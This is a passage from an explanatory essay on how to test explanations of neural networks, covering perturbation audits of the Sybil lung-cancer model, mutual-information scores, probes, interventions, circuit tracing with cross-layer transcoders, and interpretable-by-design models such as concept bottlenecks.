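Sobieski and colleagues report that the nodules' separate effects were enough for a perfect fit on most scans, and that adding pairs removed nearly all the exceptions. They take this as strong support for the claim that Sybil works like this equation, but the evidence is weaker than that, because the equation fits some scans perfectly whatever Sybil does. With one nodule, it always fits, even without pairs. With two nodules and their pair, it always fits because there are four edited scans and four numbers to fit, as in the example. Their main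 test collection, LUNA25, has 6,163 marked nodules in 4,069 scans, about 1.5 per scan, so a perfect fit was guaranteed for many of them. Even with three nodules, there are only eight scans for seven numbers. A good fit would also describe only Sybil's outputs, which many different computations could produce.

The individual effects don't depend on that claim, and they are more informative. In one scan without cancer, half of the predicted risk came from two ECG electrodes on the patient's chest. Sobieski and colleagues suspect that Sybil associates electrodes with seriously ill patients. In another scan, Sybil responded to something resembling the metal snaps of a hospital gown. In a large group of scans with confirmed cancer, the nodules contributed almost nothing to the risk estimate. For one of these, Sybil correctly predicted a high risk, which would count as a success if predictions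 were only compared with diagnoses, but removing the malignant nodules barely changed the estimate.

Sobieski and colleagues also inserted 20 nodules at about 900 positions in each of 12 scans. Sybil responded more strongly to nodules in the upper parts of the lungs, which agrees with established clinical risk models. However, its response to malignant nodules weakened towards the edge of the lung, where the most common type of lung cancer usually starts. Distance from the edge explained only 7% of the variation in the response. A statistical model that let the effect of distance differ between nodules explained 46%, though some of that increase may only reflect that some nodules get a larger response at every position.

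All these results depend on whether Sybil treats the edited scans like real ones. Two radiologists tried to tell 20 cubes of generated tissue from 20 cubes of real healthy tissue and were right about 57% of the time, which isn't significantly better than guessing. The two kinds of tissue could still look different, because even if the figure comes from 80 independent judgments, the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 68%. Sybil may also respond to patterns that radiologists don't notice.

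A better check was to replace random parts of the lung that contained no nodule. Sybil's output hardly changed, so the generated tissue probably doesn't affect it much by itself. But this check covered only the lungs, so it gives less support to the finding about electrodes, which lie outside the body. The generative model also struggled with unusually large nodules. Sobieski and colleagues name artefacts of this kind as a main limitation of their audit.

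Anyone who can run a network on new scans can use this method. However, to choose regions such as the electrodes, Sobieski and colleagues also used Sybil's attention maps, which show where it gives the most weight. The method can show that the output depends on something, but not how. For example, Sobieski and colleagues suspect that the weak response near the edge of the lung comes from the way Sybil's layers handle the borders of an image, but edited scans alone can't confirm this.

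Removing a whole nodule also can't show which of its attributes mattered. To test an explanation like "poorly defined margin", a tester would have to sharpen the margin without changing the nodule's size, texture or position, and then check that those edits are realistic too.

### Reading internal activity

A tester who can see inside the network can look for the attribute there. Elton's mutual-information test does this with a relatedness score. If $L_i$ is the activity of unit $i$ in the layer where the diagnosis and attribute paths divide, $D$ the diagnosis and $A_j$ an attribute, the score is

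$$R(A_j)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} I(L_i;D)\,I(L_i;A_j).$$

Mutual information, $I$, follows from entropy, $H$, which measures uncertainty:

$$I(X;Y)=H(X)+H(Y)-H(X,Y).$$

Elton's paper prints the right-hand side with every sign reversed. For two fair coins that always land the same way, the correct formula gives $1+1-1=1$ bit, and the printed one gives −1. The mistake does not affect the relatedness score, because both factors in each product change sign. It would affect a correlation coefficient that Elton also defines from mutual information, because calculating it would require taking the square root of a negative number.

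A high score doesn't mean that the attribute and the diagnosis are related. In this made-up example, one unit encodes both a nodule's size and margin, and the four kinds of nodule are equally common.

| Size | Margin | Unit's activity | Diagnosis | Attribute output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Sharp | 0 | Benign | Sharp |
| Small | Poorly defined | 1 | Benign | Poorly defined |
| Large | Sharp | 2 | Malignant | Sharp |
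| Large | Poorly defined | 3 | Malignant | Poorly defined |

The unit's activity determines both outputs, so its mutual information with each is 1 bit and the score is 1, the highest that one unit can contribute when both outputs are yes/no. Yet the diagnosis depends only on size. It is malignant for half of the nodules with sharp margins and half of those with poorly defined margins. The unit is related to both outputs because it carries two separate pieces of information, one used by each path.

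The score can also miss a real connection. Suppose one unit is active when the nodule is in the left lung. Another is active when the nodule is in the left lung or has a poorly defined margin, but not both. The network outputs "malignant" when only one of the two units is active, which happens exactly when the margin is poorly defined. If left and right are equally common for both kinds of margin, neither unit alone carries any information about the margin. The score is therefore zero, even though the margin determines the network's output.

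The size of the score is hard to interpret too. Adding nine exact copies of a unit to the layer would multiply that unit's contribution by ten without adding any information. Elton warns in a footnote that his approach measures only statistical relationships in the data used, not the flow of information through the network.

Another way to read internal activity is to train a *probe*, a small model that predicts an attribute from that activity and can combine many units. In the two-unit example, a probe that can represent exclusive-or would find the margin, but a linear one wouldn't. Even a suitable probe has the same basic weakness as Elton's score. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a probe shows that information can be decoded, but not that the model uses it.

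### Changing internal activity

Intervening on the unit in the table would resolve the question. Raising its activity from 2 to 3 changes the attribute output but not the diagnosis, and raising it from 1 to 3 changes the diagnosis but not the attribute output. The tester would learn that the unit affects both outputs, but that the diagnosis does not depend on what the unit encodes about the margin.

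A real network usually spreads an attribute over many units, so the tester would change them together. This is convenient in Shen and colleagues' lung network, where each attribute branch feeds the diagnosis through a layer of 64 units. The tester could take a malignant nodule with a poorly defined margin, replace the margin branch's activity with that from a nodule with a sharp margin, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the diagnosis changes.

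The copied activity may carry other information, such as size, so the experiment needs a control in which the donor nodule also has a poorly defined margin. If sharp-margined donors change 30 of 100 diagnoses and the control donors change 25, most of the effect comes from something other than the recorded margin. If the control donors change only 2, the margin is a much more plausible explanation, provided the two groups of donors are similar in size and other respects.

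Setting the units to zero is simpler than swapping, but like pasting a grey square over the nodule, it may produce activity that never occurred during training. The network's response may then reveal little about how it normally works. Swapping reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the branch may now encode a sharp margin while the image features encode a blurred one.

An intervention that has no effect is also inconclusive. If the direct route from the image features in Shen's network also carries information about the blur, and either route is enough for a malignant diagnosis, cutting off the margin branch won't change the diagnosis even though the network normally uses that branch. To detect this, the tester would have to change both routes together.

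### Surrogates built inside the network

Interventions like these require the tester to know which units to change. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic look for candidate units by fitting surrogates to the inside of a network. They applied the method to two language models, a small 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. These models predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In each layer, an attention component moves information between positions in the text, and a component called an MLP processes the information at each position. The MLP's units are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to many unrelated things.

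Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to reproduce the MLPs' outputs. Its units, which they call features, are often easier to interpret because training discourages having many of them active at once. Each feature reads the model's activity at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If $y^\ell$ is the real output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ and $\hat y^\ell$ is the transcoder's version, training minimises

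$$\sum_\ell\lVert\hat y^\ell-y^\ell\rVert^2+\text{a penalty on active features}.$$

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. The largest one for the small language model had 10 million features, and its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. The average error in reproducing the MLPs' outputs was about 11.5% for the small model and 21.7% for Haiku.

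This isn't close enough to explain individual outputs, and small errors accumulate from layer to layer. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local version with an error term at every layer,

$$e^\ell=y^\ell-\hat y^\ell,$$

which supplies whatever the features missed. They also keep the attention patterns fixed as they were in the original. The local version then gives exactly the same output as the original, and they can draw a graph of how the features and error terms affect one another and the final token.

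One graph explains how the small model completed an invented acronym, continuing the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each led to features that promote the word's first letter, and these led to features that promote "DAG".

Like the shortfall of an attribute surrogate, the error terms show how much an explanation in readable parts leaves out. They show what is missing for a single prompt, layer by layer, whereas a shortfall is one figure for a whole set of cases. In one representative graph, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt and the other 39% to error terms. In a graph for a disguised request to write malware, almost all the activity on the disguised words was error, so the graph couldn't show why the model refused.

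Like a shortfall, an error term may mean only that the surrogate is too small or badly trained, and it can't show what the missing part does. The exact match in outputs is no evidence about mechanism, because the error terms guarantee it. An attribute surrogate for the lung network would also have perfect fidelity if the tester added the surrogate's error on each nodule back to its prediction.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the replacement model may work differently from the original, and tested this with interventions. They switched off one feature in the original model and measured the effect on others. The graphs predicted the relative sizes of these effects fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made matching changes in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction),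 but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

Fixing the attention patterns can also hide steps that depend on attention. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". It didn't show how the model identified B as correct, because that step depended on attention.

Other researchers can now run such tests. The Python package *circuit-tracer* builds these graphs for models that already have transcoders and lets the user set features to chosen values. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations have published replications and extensions of the method.

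### How a replacement can go wrong

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a simple case in which a transcoder learns a mechanism that the original model doesn't have. The original model takes a list of numbers and outputs the absolute value of each one separately. Olah trained a transcoder to imitate it on random lists, but made one list, $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$, appear in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a feature that detects this list and produces the whole answer at once, even though the original model handles the list like any other.

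The penalty on active features causes this, because handling the three 1s separately takes three features, while memorising the list takes only one. The output is the same either way, so a test of fidelity on $p$ would not reveal the problem.

Changing one input slightly would reveal the difference. Suppose the memorised feature outputs $p$ multiplied by $(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ whenever that multiplier is positive, and no other feature is active. When the input is $p$, the multiplier is 1 and the output is correct. If the tester raises $x_1$ to 1.1, the original raises only the first output to 1.1, but the transcoder raises all three to 1.1.

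Olah's proposed remedy adds a training term that penalises differences between the two models' *Jacobians*, which describe how each output responds to a small change in each input. When he added it in this example, the memorised feature disappeared. He calls the work very preliminary and doubts that an exact match would be desirable in real models, where one unit often helps represent several features.

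*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a different failure, in a small model that computes true/false logic by a known mechanism. The transcoder represented the model's multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations that gave the same results. Someone reading the transcoder's graph would wrongly conclude that the model goes straight from input to answer.

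Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a milder form of this. On a prompt about capital cities, a transcoder without cross-layer features gave a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer version merged them all into the first layer. Merging makes the graph easier to read, and it may be harmless if the steps only repeat one another. But it means a short path in the graph is poor evidence that the original model takes few steps.

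### Several mechanisms can pass the same tests

Better surrogates and more interventions may still leave more than one possible explanation. The made-up network below computes the exclusive-or of two attributes in two ways and averages the results. One pair of units detects the first attribute without the second and the second without the first, while the other pair counts the attributes present and excludes the case where both are.

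| Attributes present | First without second | Second without first | Number present | Both present | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The middle four columns are the network's internal units $u_1$ to $u_4$, and its output is

$$\tfrac12(u_1+u_2)+\tfrac12(u_3-2u_4).$$

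The network answers "yes" if the output is above 0.25. A tester who looks for a *circuit*, a part of the network that can do the job alone, might keep the first pair of units and switch off the second. The output for a "yes" drops to 0.5, and every answer is still correct. Keeping only the second pair gives the same result. *how far can observation take us* uses the term "observational faithfulness" for a circuit that gives the same output as the full model on every input considered. Both circuits here meet that standard if the output is taken to be the yes-or-no answer, but neither is the whole mechanism. The tester could see this in the graded output, which falls by half whichever pair is missing.

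In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) found that several circuits in one small trained network passed the same tests, and so did several interpretations of what the parts computed. A tester who stops at the first circuit that passes may therefore report one of several explanations as if it were the only one.

It's unclear how far this result extends to larger networks. They have more parts, which allows more alternative circuits, but they also have far more possible inputs, which gives a tester more chances to tell the circuits apart. Requiring a match at every step also helps narrow down the mechanism. Olah compares this to sorting algorithms, which can produce the same sorted list in different ways. If two of them also had the same contents in memory after every step, they would probably be the same algorithm. Transcoders must meet a similar requirement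 at each layer, which limits how far they can depart from the original network, although Olah's example shows that they can still differ from it.

The ambiguity also matters less for some questions than for others. If every circuit that passes the tests depends on the ECG electrodes, a hospital doesn't need to know which circuit is right to conclude that the electrodes affect the risk estimate. Laberge and colleagues took the same approach with feature rankings, and it has the same weakness here, because a circuit nobody has found might contradict the others. Intervening on the electrodes themselves would give more direct evidence.

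### Building the constraint in

Developers can avoid some of this work by building a network whose mechanism is partly known from the start. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models for such decisions, and that the supposed trade-off between interpretability and accuracy is a myth. She also argues that if a surrogate matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original, and that otherwise the surrogate's explanation is wrong for some cases.

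The argument is strong when the surrogate and the original use the same inputs. It is weaker for the lung network, which needs only the scan. The surrogate needs a radiologist to rate each nodule first, so even a perfect surrogate wouldn't make the network unnecessary.

Elton disagrees with Rudin about the trade-off. He accepts that nobody has established it rigorously, but points out that the best systems in many fields are deep networks. Even heavily compressed networks for recognising everyday photographs need at least 100,000 parameters. He also argues that parts of the human brain seem just as opaque, yet people trust one another, partly because they can explain their decisions. He would therefore rather have networks that explain their own decisions, and then test whether the explanations are related to those decisions.

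The comparison with people doesn't help much because it assumes that their explanations reflect how they decided, which is what's in doubt for a network. Elton's evidence about current systems is better, but it only shows what developers have built so far, not what is possible. The answer probably also depends on the data. For predicting reoffending, the readable additive models fitted by Tan and colleagues were about as accurate as a random forest. Images and language are harder because the inputs are pixels or words, and a model first has to find the concepts that people would use.

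Concept bottleneck models are one answer to this, because every influence on their output has to pass through named concepts. But the names can be misleading if a concept's value also carries information the name doesn't describe, which is called leakage. Developers also need concept labels for the training data, and any fixed list of concepts will be incomplete for something as varied as language.

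Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs tried to solve these problems for Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They built a system that turned tags from millions of documents into a list of more than 33,000 concepts and then labelled over a trillion tokens of text with them. The model has a concept layer just before its final output layer. The score for each possible next token is an exact sum of contributions, so a user can see how much each concept added. The user can also strengthen or weaken a concept and watch the output change. The design includes unnamed concepts and a remainder to hold what the list doesn't cover.

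To measure how much the concept layer reduces performance, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without it, using amounts of computation that ranged over a factor of about a thousand. They report a small reduction that didn't grow with scale. By their own measures, the larger models also predicted concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average performance of open models of similar size. Training those models took roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability on performance.

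These are a developer's claims about its own product, and they need independent confirmation. If they hold up, they weaken the view that interpretability must reduce performance more as models grow. They don't refute Elton's observation about the best systems, because the developer compared its product with open models of similar size.

The concept layer also makes only the last part of the computation readable. The exact sum doesn't show how the large network before it computes which concepts apply. If the concept "lung disease" contributes to the model's choice of a word, the user can see that contribution, but not which features of the text activated the concept or whether its score also carries other information.

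Like the error terms in circuit tracing, the remainder makes the sum exact but leaves part of it unreadable. Unlike them, it is part of the model itself, so a tester can remove it and measure how much worse the predictions get. That would show, without fitting a separate surrogate, how far the named concepts fall short, although a model trained with a remainder may do worse without it than one trained to use only the concepts.
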